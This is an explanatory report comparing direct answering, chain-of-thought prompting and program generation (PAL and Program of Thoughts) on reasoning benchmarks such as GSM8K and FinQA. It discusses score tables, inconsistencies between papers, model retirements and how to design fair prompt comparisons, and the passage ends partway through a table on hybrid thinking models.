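# Comparing direct answers, chain-of-thought and program generation as ways of prompting language models on reasoning benchmarks

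## The three strategies shown on one problem

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time, producing a likely next piece at each step. A question is also text that can be continued, so people can use these models to answer questions, including ones that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, puzzles about objects in a row, and calculations with dates.

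There are three main ways to put such a question to a model. In *direct answering*, the model gives its final answer without writing any steps first. In *chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting*, it writes intermediate steps in ordinary language and then the answer. In *program generation*, it writes code, usually in Python, and an interpreter runs the code to produce the answer. Researchers compare the three by running one model on the same questions under each strategy and counting the correct answers.

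### Tokens, prompts and greedy decoding

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A rule then picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

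The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token:

$$\hat{w}_t = \arg\max_{w \in V} P(w \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $w_{<t}$ is all the text before position $t$, including the user's input and what the model has written so far. In the toy example, greedy decoding picks "all". Experimenters usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature increases the differences between scores. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0.

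For most purposes greedy decoding is a poor choice, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Reasoning questions usually have one fixed answer, though, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give this as the reason why researchers had generally used greedy decoding for them. (Their own proposal was to sample many solutions and take the most common answer.)

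In this formula, each token depends only on the tokens before it, and the model does not revise earlier tokens. Reasoning steps can therefore change the answer only if they come before it.

The prompt is the text that the user supplies. It may contain solved examples, called exemplars or demonstrations, followed by the new question. A prompt with several exemplars is called few-shot, and one with only an instruction or the bare question is called zero-shot. Exemplars change the text that the model continues, but not its weights. Jurafsky and Martin add that exemplars seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, since even exemplars with wrong answers can improve results. This makes them convenient for comparing strategies, where the experimenter wants to vary the output format.

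A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. GSM8K, a common benchmark, has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in its test set. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer matches the known one, regardless of the quality of the work leading up to it.

### What an exemplar contains

In a few-shot prompt, the three strategies differ in what follows the question in each exemplar. *PAL* (Program-aided Language Models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer and $t$ for the intermediate work. A direct-answering exemplar is the pair $\langle x, y\rangle$, a chain-of-thought exemplar is the triplet $\langle x, t, y\rangle$ with $t$ in ordinary language, and a PAL exemplar is the pair $\langle x, t\rangle$, where $t$ is a program. The prompt is a string of such exemplars followed by the new question.

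Their sample exemplar uses a question about a man named Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each.

| Strategy | What follows the question in the exemplar | What supplies the final answer to a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The answer, 11 | The model |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Two cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11; then the answer, 11 | The model |
| Program generation | Code that stores 5 and 2 * 3 in two variables and adds them | The interpreter |

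The program exemplar does not contain the number 11. Gao and colleagues left it out on purpose, because the interpreter is meant to compute it and the model is supposed to imitate what it sees. A program can still include ordinary language. In Python, the interpreter ignores anything after a # sign, so the model can explain each line of code in a comment above it. Variable names can also show what a number counts, as in `num_apples_in_basket`, although the interpreter would treat a single letter the same way.

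Zero-shot versions replace the exemplars with an instruction. The best-known one for chain-of-thought prompting is "Let's think step by step". According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), this is enough to make models write out their steps. For program generation, the instruction is to write code.

### Two hundred loaves

Gao and colleagues open their paper with a problem about a bakery. The bakers make 200 loaves. They sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store then returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves are left? The returned loaves go back into stock, so the correct answer is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

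Under direct answering, the model has to produce the number straight after the question, so if the number is wrong, nothing in the output indicates why. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a similar problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The direct answer was 27 instead of 9. The model may have lost track of one of the numbers, or it may have just produced something of about the right size.

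On the bakery problem, the chain-of-thought output that Gao and colleagues print is longer and also wrong. The model adds 93 and 39 to get 132 loaves sold, and its output states that the store returned 6 loaves. It then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 and answers 62.

With program generation the model writes a short program instead. With the variable names shortened and the comments removed, it amounts to this:

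```
baked = 200
morning = 93
afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - morning - afternoon + returned
```

In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2023) show the interpreter's output as well: 74.

The chain of thought gave the wrong answer because the model subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them. Its arithmetic was correct: 93 + 39 is 132, and 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. An interpreter given the same set-up, `200 - 93 - 39 - 6`, would also return 62. The program got the right answer because the model had written a plus sign in place of that last minus sign before the interpreter ran.

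*Planning* means deciding which quantities matter and how they combine. *Execution* means carrying out the calculations or symbol manipulations that the plan calls for. In program generation, the model still does the planning, but the interpreter handles the execution. The bakery failure was a planning failure, so it is an odd example to use in support of program generation, whose stated purpose is to help when the reasoning is correct but the answer is still wrong.

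A better example is in the paper's appendix. In the original question, a $140 bag has a 5% discount, and the model's chain of thought correctly calculates 95% of 140 as 133. Gao and colleagues then changed the price to $3,921,772.0722. The model again wrote that the answer was 95% of the price, but it gave the result as $3,730,654.0682, when the true product is about $3,725,683.47. The only error was in the arithmetic, which an interpreter would have done correctly.

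One example is not enough to tell why the model planned the bakery problem correctly in code and incorrectly in prose. Writing a separate variable for the returned loaves may have helped. The different prompt may also have led to a different continuation just by chance, in which case the prose plan could be the correct one on the next problem.

### Where the strategies came from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, popularized few-shot prompting. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing the model's weights. Each example paired an input with its output. In later comparisons, researchers used this format as the baseline and called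 it "standard" or "direct" prompting.

Direct answering worked less well on problems with many steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed part of the difficulty to the design of the transformer, the usual kind of language model. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation before it produces a token. If it must answer immediately, it does no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. Nye and colleagues proposed a "scratchpad", text in which the model records intermediate results before it answers. To add 29 and 57, for instance, it writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Writing the extra tokens allows more computation, and the model can refer back to the results stored in them. In most of their experiments they trained models to do this, though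 in some they only put a few worked examples in the prompt.

Wei and colleagues dropped the training in January 2022. Collecting thousands of good worked solutions is expensive, and they needed only eight, which they wrote by hand and placed in the prompt as question, chain of thought and answer. They wrote the steps in plain English, whereas the scratchpads had followed a fixed layout for each task, so the same method could cover commonsense questions as well as arithmetic. The distinction between scratchpads and chains of thought is blurry. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, bases it on whether the format treats earlier results as a store for later steps to reuse.

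Program generation addresses a weakness that Nye and colleagues had already described. Models could often write a program that solved a task, but they were bad at predicting a program's output, even when the program solved a task within their reach. Nye and colleagues tried to teach models to trace the execution line by line. The two papers that established program generation as a prompting strategy, both from November 2022, used a real interpreter to run the program instead. They introduced PAL and Program of Thoughts (PoT), the latter in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022).

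Chen and colleagues gave three reasons for taking computation away from the model. Models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers. They cannot solve complicated expressions such as polynomial equations, for which Python has ready-made libraries. And they are inefficient at repetition, which a program can express in a two-line loop. To illustrate the last point, they calculate that if each addition is correct with probability 0.9, the chance that fifty in a row are all correct is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The 0.9 is an assumed figure, but at any error rate above zero, each added step makes a calculation written in prose more likely to go wrong, whereas steps run by the interpreter don't add this risk.

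A reasoning model has learned in training to write long reasoning before its answer without being asked. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes this text as internal reasoning tokens that come before the response. Asking such a model for an immediate answer therefore does not guarantee direct answering, unless the experimenter can also turn the reasoning off, for example with the "none" setting that OpenAI provides on some models.

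### Why researchers compare them

The obvious reason to compare the strategies is accuracy. Someone who wants a model to answer questions about company accounts will want to know which strategy gets the most right, and both 2022 papers presented program generation mainly as a way to raise scores.

The second reason is that the strategies need different amounts of resources. A direct answer to the bakery problem takes one or a few tokens. The chain of thought takes several dozen, and since the model produces them one at a time, the user waits longer and usually pays more. A program is about as long as the chain of thought, and it also needs an interpreter and a safe place to run code that no person has checked. If two strategies are equally accurate on some kind of question, the one that needs fewer resources is the better choice.

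The third reason is the hardest to state precisely. The scores may be evidence about reasoning, and the PoT paper's subtitle refers to disentangling computation from reasoning. If a model fails with prose but succeeds with code, it may have understood the problem and only got the calculation wrong. That would be true for the discounted bag but not for the bakery, and a table of accuracies records both cases in the same way, as a question that the program got right and the chain of thought got wrong.

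The written steps show where the sign went wrong in the bakery problem, producing the 62, but they do not show what in the network caused the error. Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought a window into the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached an answer, and said that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

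## The first three-way comparisons, run on Codex in 2022

The PAL and PoT papers compared all three strategies, mainly using Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing code. (OpenAI has since reused the name for newer coding models.) The version they used, code-davinci-002, descended from GPT-3. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), its training data contained both natural language and billions of lines of public source code. It could work through a question in English or in Python, so it suited this kind of comparison. OpenAI withdrew the model long ago and the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the PAL experiment is still a good example of how to set up such a test.

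### One model, three prompts, thirteen tasks

Gao and colleagues used code-davinci-002 at temperature 0 and compared direct answering, chain-of-thought prompting and PAL on thirteen sets of questions.

Eight of the sets consist of grade-school word problems. They include GSM8K and GSM-HARD. GSM-HARD is a version of GSM8K in which Gao and colleagues replaced a number in each question with a much larger one. The other six sets mostly have shorter problems. In one MultiArith problem, a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, only 9 students want fruit, and the question is how many apples are left over.

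The remaining five sets come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. In Coloured Objects, the model reads a description of things arranged in a row and has to give, for instance, the colour of the one directly to the right of the stress ball. Penguins has questions about a table of penguins' ages, heights and weights, and a question may add or remove a penguin first. Date questions involve working out calendar dates. In Object Counting, the model has to count, for example, the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. In Repeat Copy, it has to write out a sequence of words, such as "duck" four times with a "quack" halfway through.

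For each task, Gao and colleagues used the exemplars from a published chain-of-thought prompt if one existed, and otherwise picked a few at random. They rewrote the same exemplars as programs for the PAL prompt. Some exemplars work better than others, so if the two prompts had contained different problems, a difference in score might have come from the choice of problems rather than the strategy.

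The Object Counting exemplar shows how PAL divides the work between the model and the interpreter. The program lists each vegetable with its number: 2 for potatoes, 1 each for cauliflower, lettuce and cabbage, and 2 for onions. Its last line adds the numbers. The model has to classify an onion as a vegetable and leave out the fridge, while the interpreter only does the addition, which gives 7.

### Reading the scores

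The table below shows nine of the thirteen tasks. The first three columns of numbers are accuracies in percent, and the last two are differences in percentage points.

| Task | Direct | CoT | PAL | CoT minus direct | PAL minus CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 | +45.9 | +6.4 |
| GSM-HARD | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 | +18.1 | +38.1 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 | +4.9 | +4.6 |
| MultiArith | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 | +51.9 | +3.3 |
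| Coloured Objects | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 | +10.6 | +8.8 |
| Penguins | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 | +8.1 | +14.1 |
| Date | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 | +14.9 | +11.4 |
| Object Counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 | +35.4 | +23.7 |
| Repeat Copy | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 | −12.5 | +21.8 |

Of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, Codex got about 260 right with direct answers, 865 with a chain of thought and 950 with a program. The difference of about 85 between the last two figures is a net difference, so different results on individual questions could have produced the same totals. PAL could have solved 85 extra questions and lost none, or it could have solved 185 that the chain of thought missed and failed on 100 that the chain of thought got right.

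The size of a gain also depends on how many points were left to gain. On MultiArith, PAL added only 3.3 points, but chain-of-thought prompting was already within 4.1 points of a perfect score. On Object Counting, the error rate fell from 27.0% with chain of thought to 3.3% with PAL. On GSM8K, the gain was about twice as large as on MultiArith, but PAL still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

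Most of the improvement on GSM8K and MultiArith came from writing out steps, and the interpreter added comparatively little. The interpreter helped much more on GSM-HARD, which uses the GSM8K questions with bigger numbers. Accuracy there was 42.5 points lower than on GSM8K with chain of thought, but only 10.8 points lower with PAL. Programs also helped on Coloured Objects and Penguins, whose questions involve hardly any arithmetic. On Coloured Objects, chain of thought became less accurate as the row of objects grew longer, while PAL stayed close to 100%.

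Repeat Copy is the only row in which chain of thought did worse than direct answering. The task has only 32 questions, of which chain of thought got 22 right and direct answering got 26. Chain of thought also did worse on two of the tasks that the table leaves out. On SingleOp, where each problem needs a single operation, direct answering scored 93.1 and chain of thought 91.9. On AddSub, the scores were 90.9 and 86.0. These problems are so short that the model could usually solve them without written steps.

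PAL had the highest Codex score on all thirteen tasks. The paper's abstract instead compares PAL on Codex with a chain of thought on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which PAL beats by 15 points on GSM8K. That comparison changes both the model and the strategy, so the 6.4-point difference on Codex alone is the right measure of the strategy's effect.

### Copied scores and conflicting ones

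Gao and colleagues took their direct-answering scores for most of the mathematics sets from the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper, which had tested the same Codex model with greedy decoding. The 5.0 on GSM-HARD must be an exception, because Gao and colleagues created that benchmark and it does not appear in the earlier paper.

Researchers often copy a baseline to save money, and it is reasonable when the model and the questions are the same. But another team may have formatted its prompts or marked its answers a little differently. The two papers allow a rough check on how much this matters, since both teams ran chain-of-thought prompting on code-davinci-002:

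| Task | CoT, earlier run | CoT, PAL paper | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| ASDiv | 80.4 | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| SingleEq | 93.1 | 89.1 | 96.1 |
| AddSub | 89.1 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| MultiArith | 96.2 | 95.9 | 99.2 |

The two teams' scores differ by up to 4 points, and neither team's are always higher. That difference matters little next to the 46-point gap between direct answering and chain of thought on GSM8K, but it does affect some of the smaller gaps. On ASDiv, a set of short and varied word problems, PAL scored 2.7 points above Gao and colleagues' chain-of-thought result but 0.8 points below Wei and colleagues', so the comparison is best treated as a tie.

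The PAL paper also reports some results inconsistently. In the main table, the GSM-HARD scores are 23.1 for chain-of-thought and 61.2 for PAL. In the text they are 20.1 and 61.5, and an appendix table gives 23.3 for chain-of-thought. The text also gives PAL's relative drop from GSM8K to GSM-HARD as 14.3%, which fits a GSM8K score of 71.8, found elsewhere in the appendix, but not 72.0. Perhaps some of the text dates from an earlier run. PAL leads by 38 to 41 points in every version, so the conclusion stands, but anyone quoting these results should say which version they used. This report uses the main table.

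### The result depended on the model

Program generation only works if the model can write a correct program. Gao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with three other OpenAI models, which the company had trained to follow written instructions:

| Model | CoT | PAL | PAL minus CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

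With the oldest model, text-davinci-001, chain-of-thought prompting scored about three times as high as PAL. With text-davinci-002, PAL led by 19 points. Gao and colleagues attributed the reversal to coding ability, arguing that PAL does better only once the model is good enough at code.

The history of the models supports this. As *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* explains, OpenAI built text-davinci-001 on davinci, the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, the Codex model. It tuned both the same way, by training them further on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that people had rated highly, so the main known difference between them is the base model. The newer base was better in general, and chain-of-thought gained 20 points from it, but PAL gained 57.

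This history also weakens one of the paper's claims. Gao and colleagues took the results as evidence that PAL is not limited to models of code and can work with models trained mainly on natural language. But text-davinci-002 was a tuned version of Codex, and text-davinci-003 was an improved version of text-davinci-002. PAL won on these two models and lost on the one that did not come from a code model. The results do show that a model could still write useful programs after a good deal of tuning on ordinary text.

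Chen and colleagues got 71.6% on GSM8K with PoT on code-davinci-002 but only 60.4% on text-davinci-002, and they suggested that the tuning on text had damaged the latter's ability to write code. They also tried four open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, which scored between 8.2% and 12.7%. Most of these were built for code, so training on code was evidently not enough for a high score. Chen and colleagues suspected that the models were too small and had seen too little training data. They give only PoT scores for these models, so it is unclear whether a chain of thought would have done better.

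Neither team measured coding ability separately, for instance with a programming test, and compared it with the gain from using programs. They inferred it from the models' background and from the scores it was supposed to explain. A score of 8.6 could mean that most of the programs crashed, which is plainly a coding failure, or that they ran and returned the wrong number, which may not be.

In the last two rows of the table, PAL's lead over chain of thought shrinks from 18.9 points with text-davinci-002 to 4.5 with text-davinci-003, an early sign of what came later. Chain of thought improved by 18 points between the two models, and PAL by 4.

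### Program of Thoughts and the financial questions

The PoT experiment used the same Codex model, also with greedy decoding, on a different mix of questions. Besides word problems, Chen and colleagues included three sets of questions about company finances: FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA. In these, the model must find the right figures in a table and some text from a financial report before calculating. ConvFinQA presents the questions as a conversation. The paper also reports results on some of the sets for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but none with direct answering.

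| Task | Codex direct | Codex CoT | Codex PoT | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 PoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 63.1 | 71.6 | 92.0 | 97.2 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 29.5 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 59.4 | 65.2 | 73.2 | – | – |
| FinQA | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| ConvFinQA | 40.0 | 45.6 | 64.6 | – | – |
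| TAT-QA | 55.0 | 61.4 | 69.0 | – | – |

Only part of the GSM8K row replicates the PAL result. The only new Codex score in the row is the 71.6 for PoT, which is very close to PAL's 72.0. Both papers took the direct score of 19.7 from Wei and colleagues, who are also the source of the chain-of-thought score of 63.1 and the Codex baselines on AQuA and SVAMP.

The exemplars also make this comparison less even than the PAL experiment. Chen and colleagues usually wrote 10 to 20 exemplars for a task, tried different selections on a small validation set, and kept the best four to eight. Wei and colleagues had used a single set of eight for nearly all of their arithmetic benchmarks and had not tuned it. Some of PoT's lead may therefore come from better exemplars. The difference between PoT and PAL gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Both had Codex write Python for an interpreter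 to run, yet PoT scored 85.2 on SVAMP and PAL scored 79.4. That difference of nearly 6 points is about as large as PAL's lead over chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K.

On Codex, PoT beat chain-of-thought prompting by 24.1 points on FinQA and 19.0 on ConvFinQA, compared with 8 or 9 points on each of the word-problem sets. Chen and colleagues attributed the larger gaps to calculation errors under chain-of-thought prompting, because the financial questions often involve numbers in the millions.

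An invented example shows why that would matter. A company's revenue rises from $4,218,637 to $4,590,112, and the question asks for the percentage increase. The plan is easy: subtract the old figure from the new one, divide by the old one and multiply by 100. A program can do this in one line, and the interpreter returns about 8.81. In a chain of thought, the model has to write out the result of 371,475 ÷ 4,218,637 digit by digit. Unless it also writes out the long division, it has to get each digit right without intermediate steps to refer to, and it has probably never seen this calculation in its training data. The numbers in word problems are usually much easier to work with. Gao and colleagues cite Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who found that half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8.

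The marking on FinQA favoured chain of thought. Because the model could not calculate precisely, Chen and colleagues accepted a chain-of-thought answer if it was within 0.1% of the correct one. In the example, any answer from about 8.80 to 8.81 would have counted. The FinQA gap would presumably have been wider under a stricter rule.

Still, they did not test the explanation directly. On the word problems, they also ran chain-of-thought with a calculator correcting the arithmetic. This raised Codex's GSM8K score from 63.1 to 65.4, well short of PoT's 71.6, so arithmetic errors did not account for the whole gap there. They report no such run for the financial datasets, where the calculator should have helped most.

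The best evidence that large numbers were the problem comes from GSM-HARD, which kept the questions the same but made the numbers larger. Gao and colleagues compared the model's chains of thought on the original and enlarged versions of 25 questions. They judged the reasoning nearly identical in 16 pairs and concluded that the model was mainly failing at arithmetic. Their standard was fairly loose, though. In one of the 16 pairs, about the price of contact lenses, the model applied a 10% discount in the enlarged version but ignored it in the original. Large numbers may therefore have disrupted the model's planning more often than their count indicates.

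TAT-QA also has financial questions, but PoT's lead there was only 7.6 points. Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions from TAT-QA on which PoT's answer had been marked wrong. In 47% of them the program contained the wrong values, usually because the model had taken the wrong figure from the report. In 33% it set up the calculation wrongly, and in 15% it made both mistakes. Running the program in an interpreter can't prevent these errors. The remaining 5% of answers were correct after all.

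With GPT-4, a much stronger model than Codex, the gap between chain of thought and programs almost disappeared on SVAMP (97.0 against 97.4) but was still 15.8 points on FinQA. GPT-4 with a chain of thought scored far higher than Codex with programs on GSM8K, at 92.0 against 71.6. On FinQA it scored lower, at 58.2 against 64.5, so access to an interpreter helped more there than a newer model did.

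### What has become of the models and the scores

No one can repeat these experiments on the original models through OpenAI's public service. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and noted that outsiders would no longer be able to check such results. After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for access for a limited time. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, in March 2023 and January 2024. The later date may be when researcher access ended.

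OpenAI also shut down the three text-davinci models in January 2024. It shut down the first version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version for October 23, 2026. By November, that version was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Because of the shutdowns, the open questions in the 2022 papers will probably stay unanswered. Rerunning Codex would have been the obvious way to find out which GSM-HARD figure is right, or what direct answering would have scored under PAL's own marking.

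Newer models have largely closed the gap between chain of thought and programs on grade-school problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, at temperature 0. Both prompts contained the same eight solved problems, and the programs in the PAL prompt came, with small changes, from the PAL paper. On 1,000 original GSM8K-type problems, chain of thought scored 97.9% and PAL 97.2%. With different names and numbers, the scores were 96.6% and 95.5%. Kutakh suggests that PAL's old advantage matters little at this level because the model now does the arithmetic reliably in prose.

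These figures do not show that chain of thought is now better. The sample of 1,000 contained some of the original problems many times, including one that appeared eight times. That problem alone can move a score by 0.8 points, more than the 0.7-point difference between the strategies.

Programs can still have an advantage with smaller models. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,353 GSM8K questions with solutions written in prose, Python or Lean, another programming language. On the GSM-AB test set, the copies that wrote programs did better than the one that wrote prose, and the choice of programming language made no significant difference. Because these models were trained to use each format rather than prompted to, the results are only indirectly comparable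 with those from 2022.

The gap between direct answers and written steps has lasted better. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of its answer in any order instead of strictly from left to right. On 247 GSM8K questions, the model scored 45.7% when it had to answer at once. When told to think step by step, it scored between 72.9% and 87.4%, depending on how much freedom it had over the order. Direct answers had a median length of 4 tokens, and worked answers 284.

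## Writing the three prompts and checking that the model follows them

Each strategy's score in a results table comes from one particular prompt, and another prompt for the same strategy might have scored several points higher or lower. The three prompts should therefore differ only where the strategies require it. Models often don't do what a prompt asks, so the experimenter also has to check that the model followed each one.

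### Same questions, same answer format, same effort

In a few-shot comparison, the simplest precaution is to use the same exemplar questions in the same order in all three prompts. Only the text after each question changes: a direct answer, a worked solution in prose, or a program.

The three prompts should also ask for the same answer format. Suppose a question asks for a percentage increase and the answer key has 8.81. If the chain-of-thought prompt asks for a percentage but the program prompt doesn't specify a format, a program may return 0.0881. The marking software will then count a correct solution as wrong because the prompts differed.

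The effort spent writing each prompt is harder to match. Gao and colleagues mostly reused earlier exemplars for PAL and criticized the tuning of PoT's exemplars to each dataset. They argued that reusing exemplars separates the benefit of the method from the benefit of well-chosen examples.

Their criticism is fair, but reusing exemplars also has a weakness. Earlier researchers picked those exemplars for chains of thought, and they may suit programs less well. That would put PAL at a disadvantage, which if anything makes its lead more convincing. On GSM-HARD, the exemplars could instead have put chain-of-thought prompting at a disadvantage, because they contained small numbers and the test questions contained large ones. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting large numbers into the exemplars too. The chain-of-thought score rose only from 23.3% to 23.8%, so the mismatch did not explain the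 low score.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of exemplars matters for PoT on GSM8K and on the financial questions of FinQA. They wrote 20 exemplars, drew 2, 4, 6 or 8 of them at random, and repeated each draw three times. With only two exemplars, the results varied by as much as 7 points on both datasets, and they became steadier as exemplars were added. Adding exemplars also raised the score more on GSM8K than on FinQA, which they attribute to the greater variety of GSM8K's questions.

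Variation of this size makes unequal tuning a problem. Suppose the accuracy of reasonable prompts for a given strategy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five prompts will then score, on average, about 2.3 points higher than a single prompt. If one person writes a single chain-of-thought prompt and another writes five program prompts and correctly picks the best, the extra tuning will add about 2.3 points to the measured advantage of programs.

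The remedy is to write the same number of candidate prompts for each strategy, including direct answering, choose among them on the same validation questions, and fix the choice before running the test set. Direct answering is easy to neglect because the only thing to improve in a direct exemplar is the choice of question. Wei and colleagues did at least check whether their direct prompt was too short, and found that going from 8 to 16 exemplars did not improve results enough to match chain-of-thought prompting.

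They also tested how much the wording of the chains of thought matters. Three of the paper's authors each wrote solutions to the same exemplar questions, and one of them wrote a second, terser set. On GSM8K, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Prompt | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 6.5 |
| Chain of thought, terse version | 11.1 |
| Chain of thought, first writer | 14.3 |
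| Chain of thought, second writer | 15.5 |
| Chain of thought, third writer | 17.6 |

Every chain-of-thought prompt beat direct answering, but the size of the gain depended on who wrote the prompt. The gain was 4.6 points with the terse solutions and 11.1 with the third writer's, even though the strategy was the same.

Other tasks were more sensitive. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the first writer's prompt scored 99.6% and the third writer's 71.4%. In preliminary tests on reversing a list of five items, two of Wei and colleagues could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly. Without that third person's prompt, the paper could have reported that chain of thought fails on this task.

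Sometimes one strategy includes a step that the others lack. AQuA's algebra questions are multiple choice, but a program returns a number rather than a letter, so Chen and colleagues gave the program's result back to the model and asked it to choose the closest option. In one of their examples, the program finds that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, and the model still has to convert this to a time of day. The extra step is a sensible way to get questions right, but it makes PoT's 8.8-point lead on AQuA harder to attribute to programs, since the chain-of-thought score comes from a single output.

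### Three scores for one condition

Codex's reported chain-of-thought score on GSM8K differs between papers even when they use the same exemplars. The PAL paper gives 65.6, an average over three random orders of the exemplars, with a standard deviation of 1.10. The PoT paper gives 63.1, taken from Wei and colleagues, who used a single order to save computation.

The PAL paper also includes the other figure, a chain-of-thought score of 63.1, which it compares with PAL's score in an appendix table about variable names. Gao and colleagues probably took this figure from Wei and colleagues too.

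Wang and colleagues reported a third score in the self-consistency paper. Their greedy chain-of-thought baseline, which used the same Codex model and Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars, scored 60.1.

The order of the exemplars is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 60.1 and 65.6, which is five times the standard deviation that Gao and colleagues found across orders. Differences in formatting or marking may have contributed, or OpenAI may have changed the model it served under the same name, but none of the three papers establishes the cause.

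PAL leads the first baseline by 6.4 points, the second by 8.9 and the third by 11.9. These results are enough to conclude that PAL scores higher, but measuring by how much requires running PAL and the baseline with the same code in the same week.

Exemplar order can matter much more than it did here. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on the order.

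### When a model told to answer directly reasons anyway

Codex continued the pattern in its prompt, so exemplars with bare answers were enough to get bare answers. Newer models have had further training on worked solutions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. With these models, a prompt that merely leaves out "think step by step" still produces a chain of thought, and even an explicit instruction to answer immediately may not always work.

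Leakage of this kind makes the difference between two strategies look smaller. Let $D$ be the model's accuracy when it really answers directly, $C$ its accuracy with written steps, and $\lambda$ the share of outputs in the direct condition that contain steps anyway. If the leaks are unrelated to how hard the questions are, the measured direct score is

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1-\lambda)D + \lambda C$$

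and the measured gap between the two conditions is $(1-\lambda)(C-D)$. Sprague and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 58.8% on GSM8K with direct answers and 95.8% with a chain of thought. If a fifth of the direct outputs had contained steps, the direct score would have come out at 66.2%, and the gap would have shrunk from 37.0 points to 29.6. In practice a model may be more likely to write steps on hard questions, where they help most, and then the gap would shrink further.

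Hybrid reasoning models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long stretch of reasoning before responding. The user can turn it on or off with a setting or a control word in the prompt. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether turning it off produces direct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For comparison, the paper used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that has no thinking mode.

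| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 92.8% (4,384 tokens) | 82.9% (958) | 59.9% (703) |
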